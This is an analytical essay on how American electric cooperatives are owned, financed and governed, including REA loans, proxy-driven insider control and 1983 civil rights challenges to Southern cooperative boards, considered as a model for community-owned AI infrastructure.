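# Electric Cooperatives as a Model for Community Ownership of AI Infrastructure

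## How an electric cooperative is owned and governed

An electric cooperative is a non-profit power company whose customers own it and elect its board. Rural Americans founded most of the country's cooperatives from the 1930s onward, with federal loans, after for-profit companies had declined to run lines to them. According to the *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet* from their trade body, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), 830 cooperatives now deliver power to homes and businesses, and another 60 supply them with wholesale power. Together they serve 42 million people in 48 states. They own 2.7 million miles of local distribution line, which is 42% of the national total according to NRECA's *America's Cooperative Electric Utilities* (2023), but sell only 12% of the electricity. Their territory is sparsely populated, with about eight customers per mile of line, compared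 with 32 for the rest of the industry.

AI infrastructure consists of compute (the chips, servers and data centers), the AI models that developers build on it, and the service through which people send requests to a model. Both training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests, need compute. Several groups have proposed cooperative or public ownership of one part or another. Whether the electric cooperative, whose customers own its power lines as members, is a useful pattern for them depends first on what that ownership consists of, which is rather unusual.

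### Members, votes and the board

A customer who signs up for electricity becomes a member-owner, who owns a share of the cooperative and can vote for its board. Members' votes count equally, however large their bills. At La Plata Electric Association (LPEA) in Colorado, the owner of a cabin and the owner of a factory would each have one vote. According to LPEA's *Democracy at your Cooperative* (2025), twelve directors serve three-year terms, and members in each of four districts elect their own directors from candidates who live there. Members can vote online, by mail, at a drop box or in person at the annual meeting.

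Not all cooperatives give their members equal votes. Reynolds, Gray and Kraenzle (1997), in *Voting and Representation Systems in Agricultural Cooperatives*, surveyed American farm cooperatives and found that 93% of those with farmers as direct members gave each member one vote. The rest gave more votes to members who did more business, reasoning that the heaviest users should have the most control. Electric cooperatives have a tax reason to keep equal votes, because their federal exemption depends on democratic control. Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, objects that many of them in practice follow "one meter, one vote", which ties the vote to the connection rather than the person.

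Members elect directors and can vote on changes to the bylaws. The model statutes that federal officials drafted for the states in the 1930s also let members call special meetings and start changes by petition. The board sets rates and policy and hires a general manager to carry out the policy. Members do not vote on rates, power contracts or the choice of manager, so a member who dislikes a rate increase has to persuade the directors or replace them.

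Members elect directors at or around the annual meeting. Klass and Chan (2021) point out in *Cooperative Clean Energy* that where the bylaws do not allow voting by mail, a member who stays home usually has no vote. The meeting also needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the result to be valid. Some cooperatives accept absentee ballots but do not count them toward the quorum. The 2017 bylaws of Crow Wing Power in Minnesota count a mailed ballot toward the quorum only on a question that the cooperative has put to a mail or electronic vote. A quorum rule is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for thousands, but if too few members take part, there is no valid election and the sitting directors typically stay in office.

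Some cooperatives let an absent member sign a proxy, which authorizes someone else to cast the member's vote. An undesignated proxy names no candidate, so its holder chooses one. If the holder is the board or a committee appointed by the board, each undesignated proxy gives the directors control of another vote.

Candidates often reach the ballot through a nominating committee. Klass and Chan found cooperatives where sitting directors serve on that committee or appoint it, and where the committee can reject newcomers. Boards may also fill seats that fall vacant mid-term, so the appointee first faces voters as an incumbent. These practices have ordinary justifications, since someone has to find people willing to serve and special elections cost money. But where few members vote, they can let a board more or less choose its own successors. The result is insider control, in which directors and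 managers run the cooperative without an effective check by its members, and it can arise without fraud or a breach of the bylaws.

### Capital credits

The financial side of ownership is slower and stranger. A cooperative is supposed to sell at cost, but it cannot know its costs until the year is over, so it charges somewhat more than it expects to need and ends most years with a surplus. Seto and Chasin, in *General Survey of I.R.C. 501(c)(12) Cooperatives*, a 2002 instruction text for staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explain what must happen next. The surplus belongs to the members. The cooperative divides it in proportion to the business it did with each of them, enters each share in a capital credit account under the member's name, and tells the member the amount. It may then hold on to a reasonable part of the money for new equipment, expansion or emergencies. The division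 is simple arithmetic:

member's credit = year's surplus × (member's purchases ÷ all members' purchases)

Randolph EMC, a North Carolina cooperative, had $4,596,527 to divide in this way for 2022, according to Carolina Country's *Capital Credits Allocation for 2022*. At Tideland, another cooperative in the state, a member who paid $1,200 for power in 2020 received a credit of $97.22, and one who paid $2,400 received $194.44, about 8.1 cents on the dollar in both cases, according to Carolina Country's *Margin Allocation* (2021).

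The member receives no cash at this stage. Tideland spends the money on its system and borrows less as a result. The board repays the credits when it decides the cooperative can afford to, usually starting with the oldest. LPEA follows a 21-year cycle and repaid margins from 1998 in 2019, according to its *Capital Credit FAQ*. On that schedule, the Tideland member would receive the $97.22 in 2041. If the board repaid the face amount and prices rose 3% a year in the meantime, the check would buy about what $52 bought in 2020.

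A member-owner is therefore also a lender to the cooperative, on easy terms and with no fixed due date. Under IRS rules, a cooperative cannot cancel members' credits when their membership ends, so members who move away keep their claim. According to NRECA's 2023 figures, electric cooperatives hold more than $213 billion in assets, and members' equity covers about 35% of that. Cooperatives repay members over $1.3 billion a year, which is under 2% of the equity, so the cash a member receives from ownership in a given year is generally small.

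### Two tiers

Households belong to distribution cooperatives, which deliver power over local lines and are usually too small to build a power plant. Groups of distribution cooperatives therefore own generation and transmission cooperatives (G&Ts), which generate electricity or buy it wholesale. A distribution cooperative commonly has an all-requirements contract with its G&T, which requires it to buy all or nearly all its power from that G&T, often for decades. The federal lender insisted on these contracts because a G&T with guaranteed buyers can repay its loans.

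The boards of the distribution cooperatives, not household members, choose the power-supply cooperative's directors. Smith pieced this together from several sources because no single one appeared to state it. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) describes one such board. The Arkansas supplier's only members were 17 distribution cooperatives. Each named two directors, and the board of 34 set the wholesale rates that all 17 paid.

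Sometimes there is a third level. McKenzie Electric, a distribution cooperative in North Dakota and Montana, belongs to Upper Missouri Power Cooperative, which belongs to Basin Electric, a supplier to power-supply cooperatives in nine states. McKenzie and the other distribution cooperatives in Upper Missouri each have a director on Upper Missouri's board, which sends one person to Basin's board. Klass and Chan report McKenzie's complaint that this person came from another cooperative. By McKenzie's figures, it bought 40% of Upper Missouri's power, and Upper Missouri bought 30% of Basin's. On those figures, McKenzie accounted for roughly 12% of Basin's sales, but it had no representative of its own on Basin's board when Basin decided to invest in a gasification business. McKenzie's member households were one level further removed from that decision.

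Klass and Chan think it is more accurate to describe such a dispute as a member against the other members, who make up the supplier's board, than as the supplier against its member. I think that is right, but it does little to reassure a household whose vote has to pass through two or three boards before it affects a decision about a power plant.

### Shareholders, cities and members

Local power lines are a natural monopoly because one company can serve an area more cheaply than two could. A monopolist can overcharge, so each of the three main forms of utility ownership in the United States has its own way of protecting customers.

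| | Investor-owned utility | Municipal utility | Electric cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Shareholders | The city or town | Its customers |
| Who chooses those in charge | Shareholders elect the board | Voters elect a city council, which governs the utility or appoints a commission | Member-owners elect the board, one vote each |
| Who controls rates | A state commission | Mainly the local government | In most states, the cooperative's own board |
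| Share of U.S. customers, 2019 | 64% | 16% (all government-owned utilities) | 15% |

The shares come from Klass and Chan. Power marketers, which sell electricity over other companies' wires, account for the remaining 5%. Smith calculates that investor-owned utilities served 68% of customers by 2024. Duke Energy in North Carolina, a typical investor-owned utility, has a monopoly in its territory. Elected officials appoint the five-member state commission that regulates it.

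Like a cooperative, a municipal utility has no shareholders to pay and faces few state or federal rules. Its electorate is the city's voters, who also consider schools and policing when they choose a council, whereas a cooperative's members vote only on the utility. A municipal utility can issue tax-exempt bonds, while a cooperative relies on loans and its members' retained credits.

### Why most states leave the rates alone

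The case for leaving cooperatives to govern themselves starts from the fact that their customers own them. When an investor-owned utility overcharges, its shareholders gain at its customers' expense, whereas a cooperative owes the excess back to the people who paid it. In a 2010 comment to the Department of Energy, which Smith quotes, NRECA argued that because ratepayers and owners are the same people, the law may presume that the cooperative acts in their interest. Economists add that customer ownership avoids the costs of both regulation and monopoly.

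Lawyers at the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), the federal agency that lent to the cooperatives, wrote this reasoning into a model state law in the late 1930s. The law authorized cooperatives and exempted them from rate regulation by state commissions, and by 1940 twenty-three states had adopted a version. The REA kept some control as a lender, including approval of wholesale rates, but its successor gave up many of those controls in 1995.

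The Arkansas case tested the doctrine. In 1967 the federal power commission decided that it lacked jurisdiction over the wholesale rates of cooperatives under REA supervision. A 1927 Supreme Court precedent barred states from regulating wholesale power sales across state lines. The Arkansas supplier's rates therefore had no federal or state regulator until 1979, when the Arkansas Public Service Commission claimed authority over them. The supplier argued that federal law and the Constitution's Commerce Clause forbade this.

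The cooperative lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, seven votes to two. The justices found nothing in the federal power or electrification statutes that displaced state regulation. They also declined to apply the strict 1927 rule, and asked instead whether the burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive relative to the local benefit. Justice William Brennan's opinion also addressed the argument that the state had no real interest in regulating the cooperative because a board made up entirely of the customers' representatives regulates itself. Brennan answered that there was evidence of inefficient behavior even among cooperatives, and that the Court would not second-guess a state that thought some oversight was warranted. Under the opinion, federal law could still override a particular rate, such as one too low for the supplier to repay its federal loans.

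The ruling permits states to regulate but does not require it, and most have chosen not to. As of 2020, by Klass and Chan's count, only Arizona, Hawaii, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland and Vermont fully regulated cooperative rates. Other states intervene only under certain conditions. Virginia's commission intervenes only if rates change by more than 5% within three years, and New Mexico's can review a power supplier's rates if at least three member utilities protest. Some states let each cooperative choose whether to be regulated, and in Minnesota only Dakota Electric has opted in. Even Arkansas now generally exempts its cooperatives, although the commission can still judge whether a rate is reasonable and members can petition for a review. In 2005, Congress wrote into law a federal exemption for any cooperative that has REA-type financing or sells less than four million megawatt-hours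 a year.

The weak point in the doctrine is its assumption that customers control a cooperative because they own it. If members do not in fact control the board, there is little reason to presume that it acts for them, and no outside body is in place to notice the problem. Klass and Chan mention a related drawback. A cooperative can settle questions internally without leaving a public record, whereas an investor-owned utility's decisions on the same questions are recorded in a regulator's public files.

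### The tax exemption and the 85% test

Section 501(c)(12) of the tax code exempts electric cooperatives from federal income tax, and Seto and Chasin list three requirements for the exemption. The organization must operate as a cooperative, with one vote per member, service at cost, and no outside investors controlling it or taking most of the gains. It must carry on a type of business that the section covers. At least 85% of its income each year must come from members.

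The third test limits how much of a cooperative's income can come from sources other than its members. Until 1924, the law allowed income only from members. Congress then lowered the required share to 85% so that cooperatives could, for example, earn bank interest without turning into investment companies. A cooperative with $100 million of countable income can take at most $15 million of it from other sources. To count as member income, a payment must come from a member and be for the covered service. If a bank is a member of a cooperative, its payments for service count as member income, but the interest it pays on the cooperative's deposits does not. A cooperative that fails the test in one year loses its exemption for that year and can regain it the next.

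Both of the last two requirements could be early obstacles for an AI cooperative. The section covers electric and telephone companies and "like organizations", which the IRS reads as utility-type services. The IRS has accepted water, sewerage and cable television but refused the sale of electrical equipment, and it could decide either way on computing. Selling spare computing time to outsiders, an obvious way to pay for expensive chips, would also count toward the 15% of income that may come from outside the membership. A cooperative could still form under Subchapter T of the tax code, which allows any kind of business. It could deduct the earnings from members' business that it distributes but would pay tax on those it keeps. The tax would therefore reduce retained surplus, which electric cooperatives use to pay for poles and wires.

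## How federal loans created the cooperatives, 1935 to the 1950s

An established cooperative can pay for new poles and wires out of its retained surplus, but a new one has no surplus to pay for its first line. Most electric cooperatives got their first money as a loan from the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which President Franklin Roosevelt created in May 1935. In 1930, about 85% of nonfarm households had electricity, compared with fewer than 10% of farm households (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*).

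Power companies had some evidence for their view that serving farms was unprofitable. A 1925 trade publication counted 50 to 200 customers per mile of line in cities and an average of three per mile in the country. In the same period, the industry's association supervised building lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. The Red Wing Project, a trial in Minnesota, provided evidence against this view. Its farms used 50% more electricity than the organizers had predicted, although they had free use of the appliances.

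### Third choice

The REA's first head, Morris Cooke, was an engineer and a follower of Frederick Taylor, who was known for standardizing factory work. In the 1920s Cooke had run a survey of Pennsylvania's power supply that left him preoccupied with farms. Many New Dealers wanted the government to own the power system, but according to the magazine Asterisk, Cooke cared more about getting the lines built than about who owned them, and he preferred to start with the existing companies. He told the Senate that he meant "to give industry every possible opportunity to do this themselves."

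In August 1935 Roosevelt's *Executive Order 7130* (1935) made loans available to private corporations, cooperatives and public bodies. Cooke offered the companies cheap credit if they would charge rates that farmers could afford, but he gave up after months of negotiation. Accounts of the failure differ slightly, though in both the obstacle was the price to the farmer. According to Asterisk, the companies saw too little profit in farms on any loan terms. Klass and Chan write that some companies did apply, but proposed rural rates so far above urban ones that the agency did not seriously consider their applications.

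City utilities were Cooke's second choice, but they faced legal obstacles to serving rural areas. In Illinois, custom let a city run a line up to half a mile past its limits, but anything longer involved a complicated set of statutes. A court in Washington state blocked rural service by any city utility that was not running a surplus. Many city officials also had little interest in serving farmers.

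Farmers already belonged to more than 10,700 cooperatives, most of which sold milk and eggs or bought equipment. According to Klass and Chan, about fifty cooperatives were distributing electricity by 1935, with between 20 and 200 members each. They had no federal backing. The Rural Electrification Act of May 1936 gave preference to public bodies and cooperatives. By the middle of that year, cooperatives were running 66 of the 104 projects the Rural Electrification Administration had authorized. They eventually received 90% of the money, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013), an economic study of the program's first five years.

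The $410 million in loans that Asterisk traces to the order of May 1935 belongs to the 1936 Act. In the order, *Executive Order 7037*, Roosevelt allocated only $75,000, for administration, and left project money for later. The official notes on the Act, published by GovInfo, show that Congress planned yearly appropriations through the eight years after June 1938. Mystic Stamp's *1985 22¢ Rural Electrification Administration*, a stamp dealer's history, gives the ten-year total as $410 million. Senator George Norris of Nebraska had wanted more, and Time reported that his bill first proposed $100 million a year for ten years.

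### What the agency supplied

Asterisk reports that the loans ran for 20 years at 2.88%. Kitchens and Fishback report 25-year loans at 2.69% to 3%, a rate that followed the one on long-term Treasury bonds, at a time when most similar loans cost 6%. The Act allowed up to 25 years for repayment, and Congress raised the limit to 35 in 1944. Members were not personally liable for the debt, so a farmer who joined risked only the $5 membership fee.

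A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. Before it could borrow, the group had to incorporate under state law, secure rights of way, hire a lawyer and an engineer, draw an accurate map and start negotiating for wholesale power. Few farmers had done any of this, so REA officers explained the steps at farm meetings, and the agency's lawyers advised on state law. Its staff also wrote standard procedures for obtaining easements. One was to put someone from each locality on the board, which made absentee landowners easier to trace.

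The REA paid closest attention to wholesale power because it made up about 75% of what borrowers paid out. A fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour could decide whether a project was sound, and Cooke was already turning down applications over high rates in 1935. The agency drafted standard power contracts that left out clauses it thought dangerous to small buyers. If a group could not get power for about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA might lend it money for a diesel generating station, though only 3.7% of the agency's early lending went to generation. The first power-supply cooperative was formed in Wisconsin in 1938.

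REA's engineering reflected Cooke's background. Companies had built rural lines a few farms at a time. REA engineers drew up one standard design, replaced copper and aluminum reinforcement with stronger steel, left out bulky hardware and doubled the distance between poles. Crews then built whole systems in assembly-line fashion, which cut construction time by more than 60%.

The agency also oversaw its borrowers' management. Borrowers needed its approval for their choice of managers and accountants. It helped audit their books, taught accounting by correspondence and trained managers. A new cooperative might have a manager, a bookkeeper and a board of up to 15 people, hardly any of whom had worked in construction or electricity.

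In many states it was unclear how an electric cooperative should incorporate or what it owed in place of taxes. The REA supplied a model act that settled both questions. The act also exempted cooperatives from rate regulation and gave them the power of eminent domain, so that one landowner could not block a line. Some legislatures instead set up public corporations to extend rural service.

The member-elected board was one part of the electric cooperative model. Users who wanted to copy that model to own an AI data center would have to find their own lender, engineers and lawyers.

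### What a mile of line cost a household

The companies had estimated that rural lines would cost $1,356 a mile or more. By 1937 REA projects were costing about $850 a mile, or 37% less. Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)* puts the companies' figure higher, at $1,500 to $2,000, and Kitchens and Fishback describe a fall from $2,000 to $850. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies because their estimate was for a heavier line than the REA projects built, though the lighter line was adequate.

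What mattered to a farm family was the yearly payment. For a loan repaid in equal yearly amounts, with interest rate r over n years, it is:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table shows this calculation over 20 years, assuming three households per mile. That was the 1925 country average and is close to the 3.2 customers per mile of the typical REA project. The first row adds what the companies' line would have cost on a private loan at 6%.

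| Cost of line and interest rate | Payment per mile, per year | Payment per household, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,356 at 6% | $118 | $39 |
| $1,356 at 2.88% | $90 | $30 |
| $850 at 2.88% | $56.50 | $19 |

Together, cheap credit and cheap construction halve the household's payment. Cheap construction accounts for somewhat more of the saving, whichever is applied first. Spreading the last loan over 25 years would reduce the payment to about $16. These payments cover only the debt on the line. The household also had to pay for power, house wiring and appliances.

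### Spite lines and the "REA circus"

Once cooperatives looked viable, the power companies that had declined to serve farmers tried to stop the cooperatives. In most states a cooperative could not operate where a private company already supplied power. A company could therefore run a line to a few prosperous farms and keep cooperatives out of the surrounding territory. Farmers called these "spite lines". Even where a cooperative could still reach the other farms, losing its best customers raised the cost for everyone else. In the example above, if one household in three drops out and the cooperative needs the same length of line, the yearly payment for each of the other two rises from $19 to $28.

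The companies also lobbied Congress and state legislatures for taxes heavy enough to cripple cooperatives. They bought newspaper advertisements, hired door-to-door salesmen and sponsored professors to tell farmers that cooperatives could not work. Company representatives attended organizing meetings and asked loaded questions about what would happen to a farmer's property if the loan was not repaid. A farmer stood to lose only $5, but according to Kitchens and Fishback the fear was enough to delay some cooperatives and prevent others. Many farmers were already wary because they had watched dairy and other farm cooperatives fail in the 1920s.

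The REA answered with publicity of its own. Its traveling show, the "REA circus", demonstrated electrical appliances to farm families, and private dealers joined in. The agency sent home economists to farms and published a magazine. It also paid for a film, *Power and the Land* (1940), which it advertised as a documentary although the Pulitzer Prize-winning writer Stephen Vincent Benét had scripted it.

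### What the loans achieved

By 1940 REA borrowers had built more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number of farms with electricity. By 1950 over 90% of farms had electricity. By 1955 the REA had financed 1.4 million miles of line serving 4.8 million customers, or about 3.4 per mile, the kind of density the private companies had called hopeless. Those companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, were also extending rural service, so the REA does not deserve all the credit for the national figures.

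The borrowers repaid their loans. At the end of 1942 only 0.7% were behind on principal, and in 1960 fewer than 1% of loans were more than 30 days late. Kitchens and Fishback compare this with the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, another New Deal lender, which foreclosed on 20% of its loans. The loans were still subsidized, because their interest rate was 3% when farm mortgages cost 5%. Kitchens and Fishback calculate that this difference was worth $43,389 at the outset on the average loan, or 18.9% of the principal. Because so few borrowers defaulted, the eventual cost to taxpayers was much smaller and consisted mainly of the engineering, advice and training.

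Kitchens and Fishback also tried to measure the loans' local effects. They compared changes over the 1930s with the amount the REA had lent per farm in 1,377 counties, mostly in the South and Midwest, each with fewer than 20,000 people in 1930. The agency favored places near existing power lines, where loans were more likely to be repaid, so they controlled for distance from the grid as well as for other New Deal spending. To check whether the agency had picked counties that were already doing better, they ran the same calculation on changes in the 1920s, before any of the loans were made. With the controls in place, they found no correlation.

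The results depend heavily on that check, because distance from the grid explains only 3.3% of the variation in lending and other factors must explain most of the rest. If the check holds, the average loan raised the value of output per farm by about 5.4% over the decade. That value still fell by 5% in the counties with loans, but without them it would have fallen roughly twice as much. Land values also held up better, and the loans account for about 13% of the decline in infant mortality in those counties. The loans had no clear effect on population and only small effects on shops and factories.

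Lewis and Severnini followed 2,162 rural counties from 1930 to 2000 and used a different source of variation, the opening of more than 600 large power plants between 1930 and 1960. Utilities sited the plants to serve cities and to be near fuel and cooling water, and rural customers used less than 10% of the output, so a plant's arrival had little to do with the prospects of nearby farms. But counties closer to a new plant tended to get electricity sooner.

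In the short run, electricity raised farm employment and property values but had no detectable effect on local wages or total population. Lewis and Severnini infer from the rise in land values that a typical farm household would have given up 24% of its yearly income to have electricity, and that about 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions at home. They estimate that the benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even with fewer than four farms per mile. The companies may have been right that they could not make money on farms at their own costs, but large benefits may still have gone unrealized because they did not serve them.

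The differences were larger by 2000, when counties that got electricity early had 15% more people and 18% more jobs than similar counties that got it late, decades after the late counties had caught up. Near cities, early electrification seems to have led to suburban growth, which pushed farming out. In remote counties, farming expanded and other local business grew with it.

Asterisk credits the REA's help with lasting gains of this kind, a stronger claim than Lewis and Severnini's study supports, because they measure access to electricity from any supplier. Kitchens and Fishback come closer to measuring the effect of cooperatives, which received nine-tenths of the loans, but they compare counties that had more lending with counties that had less. Neither study compares a cooperative with a company or a city that borrowed on the same terms. Both provide good evidence for the benefits of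 electricity and cheap loans, but they don't show whether member ownership added anything beyond a willing borrower.

### How much of it was self-help

In the popular story, farmers whom the power companies had turned away got together and built their own electric systems. In *Asterisk*'s careful version, federal help lowered the barriers and rural people did the rest. Price (2025), in *Recharging America*, cites the federal program as a precedent for dealing with higher power bills caused by data centers, and calls the result publicly owned and controlled. This description confuses cooperatives with city utilities, since the public's only stake in a cooperative was a loan with conditions.

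Much of the push for electric cooperatives came from Washington. Federal surveys in the 1930s found that rural people wanted electricity, but that farmers and state governments were unfamiliar with electric cooperatives and suspicious of them. Farmers still contributed a great deal. They signed up their neighbors and obtained the easements, and some worked off their dues in labor. Some cooperatives made their own arrangements with the local power company, for example by building a line and selling it to the company to operate.

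The REA left a new cooperative's board with rather few large decisions to make. Under the August 1935 order, only the REA's administrator could approve a loan contract. The agency also set or approved the specifications, decided whether the borrower would build with its own workers or a contractor, approved every construction contract and supervised the work. It had a say over managers and wholesale rates as well.

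Drawing on a 2014 dissertation by Abby Spinak, Upadhya argues in *Co-ops, Climate, and Capital* that Roosevelt's officials never meant the cooperatives to be institutions of community power. In this account, officials wanted farm families to buy goods so that consumer spending would pull manufacturing out of the Depression. Cooperatives were a politically safe way to arrange this when opponents were attacking public power as communism. REA agents urged families to borrow for refrigerators and irons as well as for wiring. Joining, wiring a house and buying the standard appliances cost around $1,000, about a year's income for a small farm.

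The agency clearly set out to build demand, since its mandate was to have electricity "used in quantities sufficient to affect rural life." Upadhya's interpretation of this is less certain, because members had their own reason to want heavy use. The debt on a line is the same however little power flows through it. A household that owes $19 a year for its share pays about 5 cents of line debt per kilowatt-hour if it uses 30 kilowatt-hours a month, and under 2 cents if it uses 100. *The New York Times* gave much the same explanation for the circus in 1940, saying that more customers would make it easier to repay the government and keep prices down. Klass and Chan also count teaching farmers democratic practice among the program's original purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a plan aimed only at selling appliances.

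Upadhya's claims about how the cooperatives ran once they existed are better supported. Annual meetings became mostly entertainment, with a report from management and a look at the latest appliances. Elections were normally uncontested, and sitting directors usually nominated the new candidates. The cooperatives still built their lines and repaid their loans, but in those years a federal lender with its own money at risk was checking their accounts and vetting their managers. The repayment record is therefore strong evidence that this supervision worked, but only weak evidence that members could hold a board to account on their own.

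## Race and board elections in the South

The bylaws gave every member a vote, and in 1983 Black members of cooperatives across the South tried to use theirs at annual meetings to replace the incumbent boards. The REA's 1939 guide for cooperative members had listed racial neutrality among the principles, according to Smith. But when the Southern Regional Council, a civil rights organization, reviewed papers that cooperatives in twelve Southern states had filed with the federal government between 1981 and 1983, it found that only 61 of 3,035 directors, or 2%, were Black, in areas where about 24% of the population was Black. *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated* (Pace, 1984) reported that no Black person had ever served on a cooperative board in Mississippi.

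### Twenty-one campaigns

The council organized challenges at twenty-one cooperatives that year. *A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996) describes them in the council's own journal, so it is largely the organizers' account. The cooperatives were in the Black Belt, an arc of poor farming counties with large Black populations that runs from Virginia to Louisiana. White planters had dominated many of these cooperatives from the start.

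Staff spent much of 1982 finding out how the cooperatives worked. State commissions kept few records. A researcher might have to plot written descriptions of local landmarks on a county highway map to learn where a Mississippi cooperative's territory ended. The staff then met civil rights and community groups in seven states, drew up the list of targets and briefed local contacts. They planned to bring enough Black members to each annual meeting to elect directors who would put the cooperative's money into jobs and local development. Organizers worked quietly, partly for their own safety and partly because a board with enough warning could collect more proxies. Some of the people they approached did not know they were members.

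Twin Counties, a cooperative in Hollandale, Mississippi, was an early example of how proxies could help keep incumbents in office. At one annual meeting the manager announced that nine members were present and that he held 569 proxies, of which 270 were eligible. He declared a quorum and used the proxies to re-elect the directors whose terms had expired. Employees had apparently asked for the proxies when customers paid their bills. For the next election the reformers held fish fries and town meetings and put up two Black candidates and one white one. About 200 of their supporters attended despite steady rain, compared with almost 300 for the incumbents. The incumbents won by 1,909 votes to 189, so roughly 1,600 of their votes must have come from absent members. The bylaws limited how many proxies one person could vote, but organizers saw employees handing out proxies to white members at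 registration.

Mecklenburg Electric, a cooperative in Virginia, charged $500 for a copy of its member list. The board planned to vote more than 7,000 proxies, then realized five days before the meeting that its opponents would probably challenge them. *Massive Electrical Resistance* (Leifermann and Quesenberry, 1996) describes the manager and his staff spending the weekend telephoning and visiting members. More than 2,500 people attended, and the board's supporters defeated the three Black challengers by a wide margin. Cora Tucker, who had helped organize their campaign, got home around midnight to find that someone had broken in and soaked her bed with heating oil.

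Organizers elsewhere also met threats, physical intimidation and racial appeals to white members. In twenty-one campaigns, they won one board election, for five seats at the Dixie cooperative in Louisiana. The council then ran short of money for fieldwork and went back to research.

### Delta: a vote of confidence

The Delta Electric Power Association in Greenwood, Mississippi, had never had a Black director, although an estimated 44% to 55% of its members were Black. Since 1967 its board had reappointed itself at meetings without a quorum. The general manager told *The New York Times* that the low attendance was "a vote of confidence in the board."

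Quesenberry (1996), in *Private Interest Law*, describes an April 1983 cooperative board election in which three Black candidates wanted to stand. The cooperative refused to give their supporters a member list until the day after the election and moved the meeting from 2 p.m. to 10 a.m. More than 100 Black members still came, a record, and most carried three proxies each, the maximum under the bylaws. The directors announced that there was no quorum and left. Those who stayed elected eleven new directors, all Black, but the old board ignored the result.

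The board called another election for June. First it removed the limit on proxies, mailed proxy forms to every member and ran advertisements asking members to return them, none of which it had done before. Forty members came to the June meeting, all of them white, and the board voted 7,587 proxies to keep itself in office. Under the old limit, those forty people could have cast at most 160 votes.

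The proxies are poor evidence of what members would have chosen in a contest, because the board could write to every member and its challengers could not. Some members who returned the forms may well have been content with the board. Regional figures also count against the manager's explanation. Leifermann and Wehner used the cooperatives' federal filings for 1995 to compare the racial makeup of customers, annual meetings and boards at 78 Black Belt cooperatives. Black people were about 26% of customers, 35% of those at annual meetings and 9% of directors. They were a larger share of attendees than of customers in nine of the eleven states. Mississippi was one of the exceptions, where they were 31% of customers and 18% of attendees.

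Few members of any race attended the meetings where boards were elected. Across 131 Southern cooperatives in 1995, 2.5% of members attended and more than twice as many, about 6%, voted by mail or proxy, so whoever collected the absent votes could usually decide the election.

Planters and their allies held the first board seats. As directors, they controlled the member list, meeting times, proxy forms and the employees who saw every customer at billing time, and they could rewrite the bylaws when a challenge came close to succeeding. Members had equal votes, but the people who already ran the local economy had far more ways to gather them. This control could keep Black members off the boards even if no bylaw mentioned race. The historian Robert Norrell told Leifermann and Wehner that Washington had set the cooperatives' democratic goals but relied on places hostile to racial equality to carry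 them out.

Poor white members lost out too, because Delta had a history of charging households more than twice the rate that large farmers paid for irrigation. Some of that gap might reflect differences in the cost of serving each group, which Leifermann and Wehner do not examine. The 1983 challenge left the same people in charge of rates and hiring, so neither changed, and the board was still all white in 1996.

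### Dixie: a trade between two groups

The Dixie Electric Membership Cooperative served the suburbs and countryside around Baton Rouge. About a third of its members were Black, mostly in the rural areas. When the council's organizers arrived in February 1983, Dixie Watch, a group of almost entirely white suburban members, was already planning to replace directors. The two groups agreed that Dixie Watch would support two of the council's candidates in districts where Dixie Watch members lived, and the council's supporters would back three Dixie Watch candidates in theirs.

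All five candidates won. Two incumbents then resigned, and their replacements gave the newcomers seven of the thirteen seats. Liefermann and Quesenberry (1996), in *A Different Type of Development*, point to election rules that were rare in the Black Belt. Members voted by mail and by district, and they could not use proxies. A candidate needed signatures from 1% of the members, about 450 people, to get on the ballot.

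Mail voting alone would not have been enough. After its 1983 election, Mecklenburg's board also began mailing ballots with the candidates' names already printed on them. Tucker and her supporters could not find out how to add a name, and by the time members could make nominations at the annual meeting, most had already voted.

Dixie's residential rates later fell by about a quarter, from 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to just under 8, according to Eugene Traylor, one of the directors elected in 1983. Without a comparison with neighboring utilities, it is hard to say how much of the fall the new board caused. Dixie also opened a business center in its old offices, where new firms could rent space and get advice. By 1996 the center had helped start 36 businesses with 256 jobs, and three of the businesses were Black-owned. Dixie secured an interest-free federal loan for a fire-truck maker, which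 hired 75 local people. Liefermann and Quesenberry give no figures for the cooperative's own workforce.

The coalition lost momentum. The new board cut the signature requirement to fifty, but nobody challenged the incumbents in the 1990s. After 1990, an average of 7.6% of members returned ballots, about half the share needed for a quorum. In 1996, two of the thirteen directors (15%) were Black, compared with a third of the membership.

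### What the Voting Rights Act reached

In *Givens v. Delta Elec. Power Ass'n*, Black members of the cooperative sued in federal district court, alleging that it had denied them, because of their race, a meaningful part in electing its board (Keady, 1983).

Congress wrote the Voting Rights Act of 1965 for governments, so it offers little remedy for discrimination in cooperative elections. Section 2, in the 1982 version reproduced in the Legal Defense Fund's *Legal Research on Voting Rights Act of 1965 (As Amended Through 1982)*, forbids discriminatory voting rules by "any State or political subdivision." According to a summary by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the Act defines voting as the steps needed to make a vote for "public or party office" effective, and a cooperative's director holds neither kind of office. According to Quesenberry, one judge called the voting-rights claim "frivolous"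 because Delta was a private corporation whose elections were open only to its members. The constitutional equal-protection claim failed for the same reason.

Black candidates had more success in elections for county and city office. In Bolivar County, which Delta also served, Black residents sued the county's board of supervisors under the Voting Rights Act, and Keady heard that case as well. By 1996, four of the five commissioners in Leflore County were Black, as were four of the seven council members in Greenwood, a city in the county. Delta's territory extended beyond Leflore County and had a smaller Black share of the population, so its board would not necessarily have had the same makeup, but an all-white board is hard to explain by population.

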